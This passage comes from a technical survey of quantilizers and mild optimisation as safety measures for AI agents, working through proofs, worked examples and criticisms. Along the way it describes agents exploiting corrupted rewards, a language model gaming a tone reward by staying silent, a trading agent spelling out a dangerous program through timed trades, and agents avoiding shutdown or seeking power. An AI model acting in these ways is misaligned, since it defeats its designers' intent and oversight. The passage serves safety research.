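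Their remedy is a quantilizer that visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least s, and stays there. By the assumption about easy environments, at least a share 1 − s of the states qualifies. In the worst case, all the corrupted states are among them and have a true reward of 0. The agent then picks an uncorrupted state with probability at least 1 − x/(1 − s) and gets at least s there, so its expected true reward is at least

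s × (1 − x/(1 − s)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − s)² = x, so the best threshold is 1 − √x and the guarantee is (1 − √x)². If x is 1%, the threshold is 0.9 and the guarantee is 0.81.

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 states are corrupted. With a threshold of 0.9, at least 100 states qualify and at most 10 of them are corrupted. A threshold of 0.98 might leave only 20 states, half of them corrupted, for a guarantee of 0.49. A threshold of 0.5 admits at least 500 states, so corruption hardly matters, but many of them may be worth only 0.5, so the guarantee is again 0.49.

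The mean-loss budget gives a slightly better guarantee than the original bound. A corrupted state can hide a loss of at most 1, so if a share x of the states is corrupted, the average hidden loss over all states is at most x. Under Everitt and colleagues' assumption, the rewards are at least as high as if they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the threshold t is at least 1 − √(2x), the solution of (1 − t)²/2 = x. At x = 1%, this guarantees about 0.86. The original bound is lower because it counts every uncorrupted state above the threshold as worth only the threshold. The improvement holds for x up to about a third.

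It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or states. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with many actions, one of which leads to a good state while all the others lead to a corrupted state with a slightly higher observed reward. Common methods that randomise the choice of action send the agent to the corrupted state almost every time, whereas a quantilizer that picks between the two states reaches the good one half the time.

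In most environments, an agent cannot collect high rewards by standing still. For these, Everitt and colleagues define a more general quantilizer, which chooses at random among policies that draw their reward from separate groups of states, because random choice would not help if all the policies relied on the same corrupted state. The general bound has the same form, but an agent that spends much of its time travelling can meet only a very low threshold. The method also requires far too much computation for practical use.

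An agent may not need to randomize if it can check a state's reward from other states. Suppose at most m states are corrupted. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2m states, since most of the reports are then correct. Human evaluations made in the laboratory might meet the first condition, and stories that describe many situations might meet the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither when states may be corrupted, because the agent learns about a state only by being there.

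Their experiments used a small grid of 25 tiles. One corrupted tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were really worth 0.9, and the other tiles 0.1. The average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs, were:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizer, s = 0.2 | Quantilizer, s = 0.5 | Quantilizer, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
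| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupted tile. Softmax Q-learning, which randomises over actions, did only slightly better. The quantilizers did much better with two or four goals, but their results varied greatly between runs because an agent that settles on the corrupted tile gets almost nothing.

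The experiment illustrates the idea but does not test the theorem, which requires many well-rewarded states. Most of these tiles are worth only 0.1. If the theorem applied, it would guarantee 0.64 with one corrupted tile in 25. All three thresholds admit just the goal tiles and the corrupted one. Choosing evenly among these tiles would yield an average of 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four goals are close to these figures. With one goal and a threshold of 0.8, the average of 0.05 means the agents ended up on the corrupted tile far more than half the time.

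### When maximin and minimax regret agree

Everitt and colleagues state their results in terms of regret, whereas most guarantees here are levels of utility. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the maximin and minimax-regret rules, although they agree only in special cases. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) identifies the main special case, in which the best achievable value is the same in every state of the world.

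The proof takes one line. If the best action is worth B under every candidate V, then

max over V of (B − E_p[V]) = B − min over V of E_p[V].

The largest regret is B minus the guarantee, so the policy that minimises the largest regret also maximises the guarantee. This is why both rules gave the same coin toss for the earlier candidates u₁ and u₂, which each have a best value of 10. Rescaling every candidate so that its best available action is worth 1 makes the two rules agree on any list of candidates, so a designer who does this doesn't need to choose between them.

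The rules usually disagree again when the candidates have different weights. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) multiplies the welfare in each state by the degree to which that state belongs among the possibilities. This works reasonably for expected welfare and minimax regret, but under maximin it violates two of the paper's conditions for a reasonable rule. For example, if an action is worth 5 in a doubtful state, a weight of 0.01 reduces this to 0.05, which may become the lowest value and determine the choice under maximin. The same weight also reduces a regret of 5 to 0.05, but minimax regret depends on the largest regret, so the doubtful state loses its influence.

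With a mean-loss budget, the best achievable value varies with V, so the one-line proof does not apply. The rules can still agree if the designers measure regret against the reference distribution. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) similarly measures treatment policies both against fixed policies, such as treating everyone, and against an ideal policy. Here the regret against D is

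E_D[V] − E_p[V] = E_D[U] − E_p[U] + E_p[C] − E_D[C].

Each unit of budget on action a adds p(a)/D(a) to the agent's loss but also takes 1 from the benchmark. The adversary still does best by choosing the action with the highest density ratio, and the largest regret is

(E_D[U] − k) − G(p).

The term in brackets does not depend on the policy, so the agent should always choose the same quantilizer as under maximin. At k = 0.4, the largest regret against D is 5.1 − 7.67 = −2.57, so the 0.3-quantilizer beats imitation by at least 2.57 whatever the adversary does.

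Ordinary regret is different, because the benchmark is the best single action under the true utility function. The adversary wants to leave one good action b untouched and put the loss on others that the agent takes often. The largest regret is therefore

max over b of [U(b) + k × max p(a)/D(a)] − E_p[U], where the inner maximum is over actions a other than b.

At k = 0.4, the 0.3-quantilizer has a largest regret of 2.33. The agent can reduce this to 1.75 by taking action 10 half the time and actions 9 and 8 a quarter of the time each. Extra probability on action 10 is less risky when the agent is minimizing its largest regret, because an adversary that attacks action 10 also lowers the benchmark from 10 to 9. However, the change lowers the agent's guarantee from 7.67 to 7.25.

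This difference disappears when no single action has positive probability under D. If action 10 has infinitely many versions, the adversary can leave one version untouched as the benchmark and attack the rest. The largest regret is then the highest proxy utility minus G(p), and both rules select the same quantilizer. The same is nearly true when D spreads probability over very many similar actions, as it would for a language model writing long answers.

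The table lists the conditions under which maximin agrees with another rule:

| Maximin gives the same policy as | Condition | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Every candidate utility function has the same best value | Depends on the candidates |
| Surviving the largest budget for a target | Non-negative hidden losses with a mean of at most k under D; the target equals the best guarantee | The quantilizer with the target as its threshold |
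| Minimising regret against D | Non-negative hidden losses with a mean of at most k under D | The same quantilizer |
| Minimising ordinary regret | The same budget, and no single action has positive probability under D | The same quantilizer |
| Maximising U | The only limit is that no hidden loss exceeds c | The top-rated action |
| Imitation | The only limit is on the signed mean of the hidden loss under D | D itself |

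## What quantilization needs: a safe reference, a known budget and a random draw

A quantilizer is the best policy against a mean-loss budget only if the reference distribution D is tolerably safe, the budget is about right, and the hidden losses do not depend on which action the agent happens to draw. Critics have disputed all three assumptions.

### When ordinary behaviour is costly

Quantilizing can multiply D's risks by up to 1/q, so a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe under D may become one in 10,000 for a 0.01-quantilizer. Whether designers can accept this depends partly on how hard the task is. If people would come up with a working plan only once in a million attempts, the agent needs a q of about one in a million to find one reliably. The bound on the chance of catastrophe then rises to 1, so it gives no protection.

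MIRI reports a related weakness that Taylor pointed out. Quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions under D tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, an agent might allocate hospital beds using a proxy that counts only the hospital's income. When staff decide, each decision does an average of 102 units of good to the admitted patient and 100 units of harm to a patient who has to wait, so their behaviour is mildly good overall. But if all the harm falls in the tenth of decisions that earn the most, a 0.1-quantilizer causes an average harm of 1,000, and those decisions might not benefit patients at all. The agent's guarantee is then terrible unless the extra income is worth more than 1,000.

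Carey showed that a limit on the average net effect justifies a departure from D only if designers can also limit the hidden gains or the hidden losses of single actions. Taylor suggested requiring the agent to have a low impact only within a specified domain.

Stuart Armstrong has described how a quantilizer can fail even if D is fairly harmless. Suppose 90% of D's probability is on ordinary actions with a proxy utility of 3, 9.9% is on skilled actions rated 8, and 0.1% is on exploits rated 10. The proxy is right about the ordinary and skilled actions, but every exploit has a hidden loss of 50. The expected true utility then depends on q as follows:

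| q | Expected true utility |
|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 3.45 |
| 0.5 | 3.90 |
| 0.1 | 7.52 |
| 0.01 | 3.20 |
| 0.001 | −40 |

If q is too large, the agent mostly takes mediocre actions, and if q is too small, it mostly takes exploits. Designers who know the budget avoid both failures. Here the budget is 0.05, the average hidden loss under D, and the threshold equation gives q = 0.1 and a guarantee of 7.52.

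Armstrong's worst case is a proxy that rates actions highly only if they do harm. If the skilled actions also had a hidden loss of 50, the budget would be 5 and the 0.1-quantilizer would average about −42. The agent should then do nothing, or imitate D if it has to act. Armstrong treats the problem as a fault in the proxy, which no choice of q can repair.

He also considered drawing from all actions whose proxy utility is within some percentage of the best. This admits fewer mediocre actions but may leave only exploits, as a 10% margin would here. Another of his ideas is to make it easy for the agent to succeed safely. Designers could ask for a single paperclip, give no credit for more, and leave the agent the tools and metal to make one. Many harmless plans would then share the top score.

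### The argument from bits

Another criticism is that quantilization adds nothing to the older idea of limiting how much information an AI system can output. An optimiser that must describe its strategy in n bits can choose from 2ⁿ strategies. If D generates strategies from random bits, it produces the best of these with probability about 1/2ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ scores at least as well. Conversely, the optimiser can use a pseudo-random generator to list strategies drawn from D. One from the top 1/2ⁿ will almost certainly appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries, and the optimiser can give its position in about n bits.

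Apart from a fixed number of extra bits, a q-quantilizer therefore scores as well as an optimiser limited to log₂(1/q) bits, which is fewer than 7 bits for q = 0.01. Researchers at MIRI had already considered output limits and found them unsatisfactory, so the critic concluded that quantilizers fail too.

However, the comparison depends on D. Suppose a harmful program takes 20 bits to describe. If D generated strategies from random bits, it would produce that program about once in a million draws. But if D describes human behaviour, and people would write the program once in a trillion times, a quantilizer with q = 1/2²⁰ chooses it with probability at most about one in a million. An optimiser limited to 20 bits chooses it every time if the proxy rates it highest. The equivalence also covers only proxy utility. Two agents with the same proxy score can have very different hidden losses if one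 spreads its choices over many actions and the other commits to a single one.

The number of bits is still useful because it measures how far the agent departs from D. If a q-quantilizer's top fraction contains only whole actions, its KL divergence from D is log₂(1/q) bits.

### Learning the reference from people

Nobody has a description of what people would do in every situation, so designers would probably train a model to predict human behaviour and use that model as D. In a discussion published by the research organisation Forethought, a researcher who has proposed risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

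*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a learned reference may be much less safe than the people it imitates. The paper studies limits on KL divergence, but the same problem affects quantilizers. Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model trained on limited data gives it a probability of 0.001. The model is still an excellent predictor, yet a 0.001-quantilizer that uses it as D could take the action every time, whereas one that used the real human distribution never would.

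More data does not easily solve the problem, because a careful predictor must stay uncertain about situations it has never encountered. For any hypothesis about how people behave, another hypothesis matches it until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximising the reward. Past behaviour is no evidence against the second hypothesis. If the predictor favours hypotheses that can be written as short programs, and the event and the switch take 20 extra bits to describe, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the first. After the event, a quantilizer over whole courses of action with q = 1/2²⁰ could then score as highly as the reward-maximising course.

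Cohen and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for KL divergence. As the training data grows, the simplest unprecedented event becomes more complex, so designers can safely allow a larger divergence. This safe limit rises extremely slowly, because the complexity of that event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues' proof concerns an idealised predictor that nobody could run, so they also trained a language model to play a teacher. It was rewarded for the positive tone of a student's replies, and its KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) over a conversation. A quantilizer with q of about one in 22,000 has the same divergence. The teacher learned to say nothing in many of its turns, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000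 conversations in the training data has a teacher who stays silent this way. Another language model rated the original model's transcripts better in about 85% of comparisons.

Their proposed remedy is a more cautious predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. For example, one hypothesis might give three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another might give them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The cautious predictor gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true human distribution D is among the plausible hypotheses, the predictor's probability M(a) never exceeds D(a). A quantilizer that uses M as its reference then satisfies

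p(a) ≤ M(a)/q ≤ D(a)/q,

so it keeps the guarantee it would have with the real D. It may have to stop and ask for help often, although the chance of asking falls toward zero over time. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this predictor efficiently.

### Whether quantilizers seek power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, argues that agents can seek power without maximising anything. It concerns agents whose choices designers can redirect by changing a parameter, such as the utility function. In a simple version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die at once, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to rank these three outcomes, and four of them put a fruit first. Most utility functions therefore lead a maximiser to stay alive, which counts as seeking power because it keeps more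 outcomes available.

The proof requires only that rearranging the agent's utilities changes its choice in the right way. Turner notes that agents that settle for any good enough option also meet this condition, as do quantilizers whose D is uniform over plans.

But a uniform D is a poor model of human behaviour. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or avoid it in one of two ways, and D gives each way of avoiding it a probability of 0.001. A 0.1-quantilizer then avoids shutdown with probability at most 0.02, however the designers rearrange its utilities. The theorem does not apply to this agent, because no rearrangement makes it more likely to avoid shutdown than to accept it. MIRI similarly expects a quantilizer to be less likely to seize resources if doing so is highly unusual under D.

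Turner points out a gap in this defence. People will probably rerun an agent that achieves nothing, so D must also be safe when restricted to plans that achieve something. Suppose one plan in 1,000 under D has any notable effect, the proxy rates all such plans highest, and one in ten of them involves seeking power. A 0.01-quantilizer then has a notable effect 10% of the time and seeks power 1% of the time. If its users rerun it until it has a notable effect, there is a one in ten chance that the result involves seeking power.

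Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions how much danger such results establish. Even if power would help with most goals, an agent might not pursue it, let alone pursue it until humanity has permanently lost control. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the leading theorems do not show that AI agents would lack such concerns.

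This reply is weaker when the utility function may be wrong, since the proxy might omit those concerns. But it does show that counting utility functions is not enough, because designers do not pick one at random from all possible rearrangements. The probability that they end up with a dangerous one depends on how they choose.

### Estimating the budget from tests

Even with a good D, designers need to know the average hidden loss under it. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen proposed setting the agent's caution from a generalisation bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases like those it was trained on. The simplest way to get one is to test the proxy on examples not used to train it.

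For example, suppose hidden losses lie between 0 and 10, and people judge the true utility of 1,000 actions drawn from D. They find an average hidden loss of 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, adds a margin of

10 × √(ln(100)/2,000) ≈ 0.48

for 99% confidence, so the designers can use a budget of 0.68. If D covers a continuum of actions with proxy utilities spread evenly from 0 to 10, the best q is about 0.37 and the guarantee is 6.3. Testing 10,000 actions with the same average loss reduces the budget to 0.35 and raises the guarantee to 7.3. The agent can thus optimise harder as the evidence for its proxy improves.

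The method is much less useful for rare disasters. If D causes a disaster once in 10,000 actions, 1,000 tests will show no disaster about 90% of the time. The inequality accounts for this possibility only through the largest possible loss. If that loss is 10,000 instead of 10, the margin rises from 0.48 to 480, and the agent should do nothing. To justify a smaller budget, designers need some other reason to think D is safe.

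Gillen's full proposal gives the agent a probability distribution for the true utility of each action, instead of using a single number for the hidden loss. The bound limits the average, under D, of the negative log density that this distribution assigns to the true utility. A small average means that the agent's beliefs about ordinary actions are accurate.

A simplified version shows how this changes the policy. Let the agent's belief about each action's utility be a normal distribution with mean U(a) and standard deviation s(a). Apart from a constant, a hidden loss of C then uses C²/(2s²) of the budget, so the adversary can do more harm where the agent's estimate is vaguer. By the earlier argument for squared losses, the best policy is

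p(a) ∝ D(a) × max(U(a) − t, 0)/s(a)².

In the ten-action example with threshold t = 7, the agent takes actions 8, 9 and 10 with probabilities 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50 if all the estimates have the same standard deviation. If the estimate for action 10 has five times the standard deviation of the others, the probabilities become 0.32, 0.64 and 0.04.

Gillen's version can exclude the top actions altogether, because utilities in his model have a lowest possible value. If the estimate for an action is so vague that the adversary can assign it this value using almost none of the budget, the agent should leave the action out. An ordinary quantilizer has no reason to do this, because a hidden loss of a given size uses the same amount of its budget however well the agent knows the action.

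### How much a wrong budget matters

Bounds of this kind can be far too high. Gillen mentions a bound of about 16% on the error rate of a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, when the estimated rate is 1.8%. However, a quantilizer's guarantee is not very sensitive to moderate mistakes in the budget.

Suppose the designers of the agent with ten actions assume a budget of 0.4 when it is really 0.8. The agent uses the 0.3-quantilizer, which guarantees

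9 − 0.8/0.3 = 6.33.

The best possible guarantee at a budget of 0.8 is 6.5, so the mistake lowers the guarantee by only 0.17. An agent that always takes action 10 guarantees 2. If the designers make the opposite mistake and assume 0.8 when the budget is 0.4, the agent guarantees 7.5 instead of 7.67, which is also a loss of 0.17.

Larger mistakes have less symmetrical effects. In the example with a continuum of actions, suppose the budget is 0.1 and the designers assume 1. The agent is too cautious and guarantees 7.5 when it could guarantee 8.6. If the budget is 1 and they assume 0.1, the agent guarantees only 2.2 when it could guarantee 5.5. Underestimating the budget tenfold lowers the guarantee by about three times as much as overestimating it tenfold, so designers in doubt should prefer the higher figure.

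One can also ask how much designers would have to tell an agent before it could safely maximise its proxy. Marklund and colleagues answer this with a lower bound on the number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/a) × KL(v‖v₀).

Here v is the level of true reward below which a result counts as catastrophic, and v₀ is slightly above the average true reward from competently pursuing an unrelated goal. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities v and v₀. The number a is the largest average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for.

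If v is 0.5 and v₀ is 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The KL term is divided by a because most of the safe outcomes the designers describe will turn out to be unattainable, so they need contingency plans. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains an energy grid's software, describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and the designers might need to describe millions or billions of them.

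The basic theorem assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes with the same reward, but still treat the groups as unrelated. Human preferences probably have more structure, which would reduce the number of bits.

Their result that a limited agent can be both safe and useful requires much less information. For any number of bits above zero, some proxy with at most that much information, combined with a KL penalty of some strength, beats the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the reward. This holds if some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. However, the theorem does not give the strength of the penalty or show that the designers' own proxy is one that works. A budget under D requires stronger assumptions, but it gives designers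 a specific q.

### Why the agent should draw at random

Randomising never benefits a Bayesian agent. A quantilizer's top actions are all equally good under the least favourable losses, so the random draw helps only because the adversary must choose those losses before seeing which action is drawn. At k = 0.4, an adversary that saw the draw first would put the whole loss of 4 on the drawn action. The 0.3-quantilizer would then guarantee only 5, whereas always taking action 10 would guarantee 6.

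This order of moves is usually reasonable, because the proxy's errors exist before the agent acts. But the draw gives no protection if someone can predict it and profit from it. For example, other traders might learn how a trading agent generates its random numbers and place their orders accordingly.

Some people still find it odd to let chance decide. In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued, in reply to Daniel Ellsberg's two-urn paradox, that tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on removes the uncertainty about the chance of winning, so there seems to be no reason to pay extra for the known urn. But after the coin lands, the person holds a bet on one colour from the unknown urn, which is the kind of bet they wanted to avoid. The coin helps only if they judge the whole plan in advance and stick to it.

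A quantilizer could face the same problem. If it draws action 8 and then reconsiders, it will find that action 8 guarantees only 4, while action 10 guarantees 6. If it then redraws or switches, it loses the guarantee of 7.67, because that guarantee applies to the policy as a whole and not to the single action drawn. Designers can prevent this by building the agent to carry out whatever it draws.

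In 2019, Erick Delage, Daniel Kuhn and Wolfram Wiesemann studied when a random decision lowers risk. According to *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023), they distinguish risk measures under which randomising can help from those under which it never helps when the probabilities are known, and they discuss when it helps if the probabilities are uncertain.

Conditional value at risk never rewards randomising when the probabilities are known. The average of the worst fraction α of results X is

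the maximum over t of t − E[max(t − X, 0)]/α.

For a fixed t, a coin toss between two actions gives the average of their values. The best t for the toss may not be the best for either action, so the toss cannot score higher than the better action.

This seems to conflict with the earlier example, in which an agent with 80% confidence in u₁ = (10, 0, 4) and 20% in u₂ = (0, 10, 4) did best by tossing a coin between actions 1 and 2 when α was small. That agent averaged over the coin toss within each candidate before looking at the worst candidates, so the even mix was worth 5. If it looked at the worst final results instead, the mix would be worth 0 at α = 0.2, because it yields 0 half the time, and the agent should take action 3 for a certain 4. Designers who care about the result of a single irreversible decision may therefore reasonably reject the random draw, while those who care about expected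 true utility under each candidate have reason to accept it.

Allowing random choice can also make a good decision rule easier to compute, according to *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025).

### Using safety criteria instead of chance

An agent with several acceptable plans could choose the safest instead of one at random. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig leads a project on such agents. Its description, *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs*, argues that AI safety research should put more effort into agents that do not maximise an objective. The project tries to do without utility functions altogether, including the kind of proxy utility function that quantilizers still use to rank actions.

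The designers give such an agent an aspiration, for example a range in which some measurable result should fall. Many plans will usually satisfy it, and the agent chooses among them by general safety criteria, such as how much power or how many resources a plan would give the agent, or how many different states of the world it could reach afterward. Heitzig objects to random choice because unsafe plans may not be rare enough. If a tenth of the plans that satisfy an aspiration are dangerous, an agent that picks uniformly at random will choose a dangerous one a tenth of the time, although a simple check might have ruled it out.

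The safety criteria can be wrong too, and an agent that uses them to pick a single plan loses the protection of the random draw. In the ten-action example at k = 0.4, suppose the agent uses the criteria to pick action 8. If only the budget limits that action's hidden loss, the agent's guarantee is 4. To match the 0.3-quantilizer's guarantee of 7.67, the criteria must ensure that the hidden loss is at most 0.33.

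Designers could also combine the two methods, using the criteria to remove suspicious actions from D and then quantilizing over the rest. If the criteria remove a tenth of D's probability but nine tenths of its hidden loss, the average hidden loss of what remains falls from 0.4 to about 0.044. The agent could then use a much smaller q for the same worst-case loss, and the random draw would still protect it against dangers the criteria missed.

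## Repeated and sequential decisions

The guarantees so far cover a single draw. An agent that trades shares or maintains software draws many times, and actions that are harmless on their own can do harm together.

### How the bound compounds

When decisions are independent, the density ratio of a whole sequence is the product of the ratios of the single decisions. If an agent q-quantilizes each of n decisions separately, its expected hidden loss can therefore be up to

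(1/q)ⁿ

times that of the reference distribution D. For q = 0.5 and n = 20, this is about a million. Some losses reach the limit. If a disaster occurs only when all 20 actions come from the half that the proxy rates higher, D causes it about once in a million sequences and the agent causes it every time.

The agent could instead rank whole sequences and quantilize once. Taylor compared the two methods in two identical games. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and D is uniform over these numbers. An agent that draws each number from the top 12.5% always names two numbers between 0.875 and 1. Under D, this happens one time in 64, so if all the hidden loss comes from such pairs, the agent's expected loss is 64 times D's. An agent that draws from the top 12.5% of pairs picks uniformly among those that add up to at least 1.5. Its expected loss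 is at most 8 times D's, because these pairs make up an eighth of all pairs.

The tighter limit reduces average proxy utility from 1.875 to 1.67. The difference grows with more games. In 20 such games, drawing each number from the top half yields an average of 15, compared with about 11 when drawing from the top half of all sequences. The agent would need a q of roughly one in 12,500 to average 15 by quantilizing whole sequences. Its loss could then be about 12,500 times D's, still far below the factor of a million that separate draws allow.

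### Losses that add up

The compounding disappears if the hidden loss of a sequence is the sum of a separate loss for each action. The expected loss is then

E_p[C(a₁)] + … + E_p[C(aₙ)] ≤ (1/q) × (E_D[C(a₁)] + … + E_D[C(aₙ)]),

so 20 separate draws with q = 0.5 at most double D's total loss. This additive condition is reasonable for an agent whose only hidden fault is that it slightly overpays on each trade.

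Taylor showed how the condition can fail. A trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and D chooses between the two by tossing a coin. Another computer happens to record each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The agent could time its trades to spell out a dangerous AI system. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under D, so under the additive condition this plan would seem at most twice as harmful as tossing coins, even though D would almost never produce that program.

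An agent that quantilized every trade independently would not spell out the program either. Taylor therefore asked whether some condition between the two could permit independent quantilization but rule out the coded message. A partial answer is to assume that the hidden loss is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m decisions. If the agent quantilizes each decision independently, its loss is at most (1/q)^m times D's, however many decisions it makes. With q = 0.5 and losses that arise from pairs of actions (m = 2), the factor is 4. To rely on this bound, the designers still need to know that no larger combination of actions is dangerous.

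### Quantilal control

Decisions are often not independent, because early actions change the situations the agent faces later. The agent can then reach situations that D rarely reaches, and D's behaviour there may be unsafe.

A Markov decision process is the standard model of such problems. At each step the agent is in one of several states and chooses an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. In the version that Kosoy studied in 2018, each state also has a reward, and later rewards count for less.

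Let Z_p(s) be the share of its time that an agent with policy p spends in state s, with later visits again counting for less. Let R(s) be the proxy reward and η the budget, which limits the average hidden loss over the states that the reference policy visits. As in the single-decision game, the adversary does best to attack where the ratio is highest, here the state with the largest Z_p(s)/Z_D(s), so the guarantee is

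Σ Z_p(s) R(s) − η × max Z_p(s)/Z_D(s).

Kosoy calls a policy that maximises this expression quantilal. If the agent could divide its time between states however it liked, it would quantilize over states. But it can visit only the states its actions lead to.

For example, a robot starts in a hall and goes to one of ten rooms, where it stays. Each room's reward equals its number, from 1 to 10. The robot can walk straight to rooms 2 to 9, but the only way to room 10 is a lift that takes it to room 1 half the time. The reference policy takes the lift with probability 0.2 and goes to each of the other eight rooms with probability 0.1, so it is equally likely to end up in any room. With η = 0.4, an agent that could choose its room freely would divide its time between rooms 8, 9 and 10. The robot should instead go to rooms 7, 8 and 9 with equal probability, which guarantees about 6.67, ignoring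 the first step in the hall. It avoids the lift because the average reward from taking it is 5.5.

As with ordinary optimal policies, there is always a quantilal policy that is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the time. This holds because the guarantee depends only on how often the agent visits each state. If a policy treats different histories differently, the agent can average its action probabilities over all the histories that lead to the same state at the same time, without changing how often it visits each state. If the weight on later rewards shrinks by a constant factor at each step, there is likewise a stationary quantilal policy, which depends only on the state.

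Computing the policy is also feasible. Kosoy first showed how to approximate it in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) then gave a linear program that finds one exactly. Its variables are the guarantee, which it maximizes, and the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. One set of constraints makes these shares consistent with how the environment moves the agent between states. Another requires the guarantee to hold against an adversary that puts its whole budget on any one state. Dividing each share by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action there.

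Every ordinary Markov decision process of this kind has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a quantilal policy may have to, as when the robot must choose at random between three rooms. A quantilal policy also depends on where the agent starts, because the starting state affects which states the reference policy tends to visit, whereas an ordinary optimal policy can be best from every starting state.

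### Limiting actions or limiting visits

A cap on how far the agent departs from D in each choice can be much weaker than a cap on how often it visits each state relative to D. For example, a corridor might have 20 junctions where D turns left or right with equal probability, and only 20 right turns in a row lead to the server room. At each junction, an agent that always turns right takes no action more than twice as often as D does. But it reaches the server room every time, while D reaches it about once in a million attempts. A cap on state visits can prevent this.

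A limit on actions can also be needlessly strict. Suppose two doors lead to the same room and D uses the second door once in 1,000 times. An agent that always uses the second door has a density ratio of 1,000 for that action but visits the room no more often than D. The limit on visits permits this, which is sensible unless the second door sets off an alarm that the state description omits.

The share-trading example raises the same problem. If the state records only the current share price, a limit on visits cannot detect the coded program. If the state includes the file, the limit works, but a file of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states is useless.

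KL penalties also come in both forms. The usual one compares the agent's action probabilities with D's in each state the agent reaches. Brekelmans and colleagues also analyse the penalty used in an older learning method, Relative Entropy Policy Search, which compares the agent's and D's shares of visits to each combination of state and action. The penalty on actions limits the adversary separately in every state. If D takes an action half the time in some state, the hidden loss of that action is at most λ log 2, or about 0.69λ, even if D almost never reaches the state. The penalty on visits sets one limit across all combinations, so if D spends a millionth of its time in that state, the action's hidden loss can be about 14.5λ.

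Penalizing actions therefore means assuming that the proxy is as reliable in states D never visits as in familiar ones. The general quantilizer of Everitt and colleagues also uses state visits. It favours policies that get reward from more states, because such policies are less likely to depend only on corrupted states.

### When an observation overturns the plan

Quantilal control assumes the agent knows how its actions change the state. If the agent also learns as it acts, a worst-case rule can recommend one plan in advance and then a different action after an observation.

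Suppose the agent must choose between two of the earlier actions. Action 1 is worth 10 under u₁ and 0 under u₂, and action 3 is worth 4 under both. The designers know that each candidate has probability 1/2. Before acting, the agent will receive a message that is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", but nobody knows what the message means. "Yes" might be evidence for u₁, for u₂ or for neither. The set Γ contains every prior that fits these facts.

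Before the message arrives, the best plan is to take action 1 whatever the message is, because this has an expected utility of 5 under every prior in Γ. After the message "yes", the probability of u₁ could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on what the message means, so action 1 guarantees only 0 and action 3 guarantees 4. The agent switches to action 3, as it would after "no", and ends up with 4 instead of the expected utility of 5 that its original plan guaranteed. If it foresaw this, it would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to avoid reading the message. An agent that averages over a single prior never has such a reason to avoid free information.

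Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, attribute the reversal to confusing two games against a bookmaker who picks the worst distribution in the set for the agent. If the bookmaker picks before the observation, the agent should choose a whole plan in advance, and sometimes the best plan ignores the observation. If the bookmaker picks afterwards, the agent should update every distribution in the set and then take the action with the best worst case. If the set contains only one distribution, the two games are the same.

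One response is to commit to the plan. This suits the example if the meaning of the message was fixed before it arrived, because no adversary can then change that meaning in reply. But the agent must work out in advance what to do after every possible observation, and follow the plan even when another action looks safer.

Designers can instead restrict the set of priors. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified a condition called rectangularity, under which any permitted belief after one observation can be combined with any permitted belief after another. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular and every prior in the set gives every observation positive probability, a plan is best in advance exactly when it is best after each observation.

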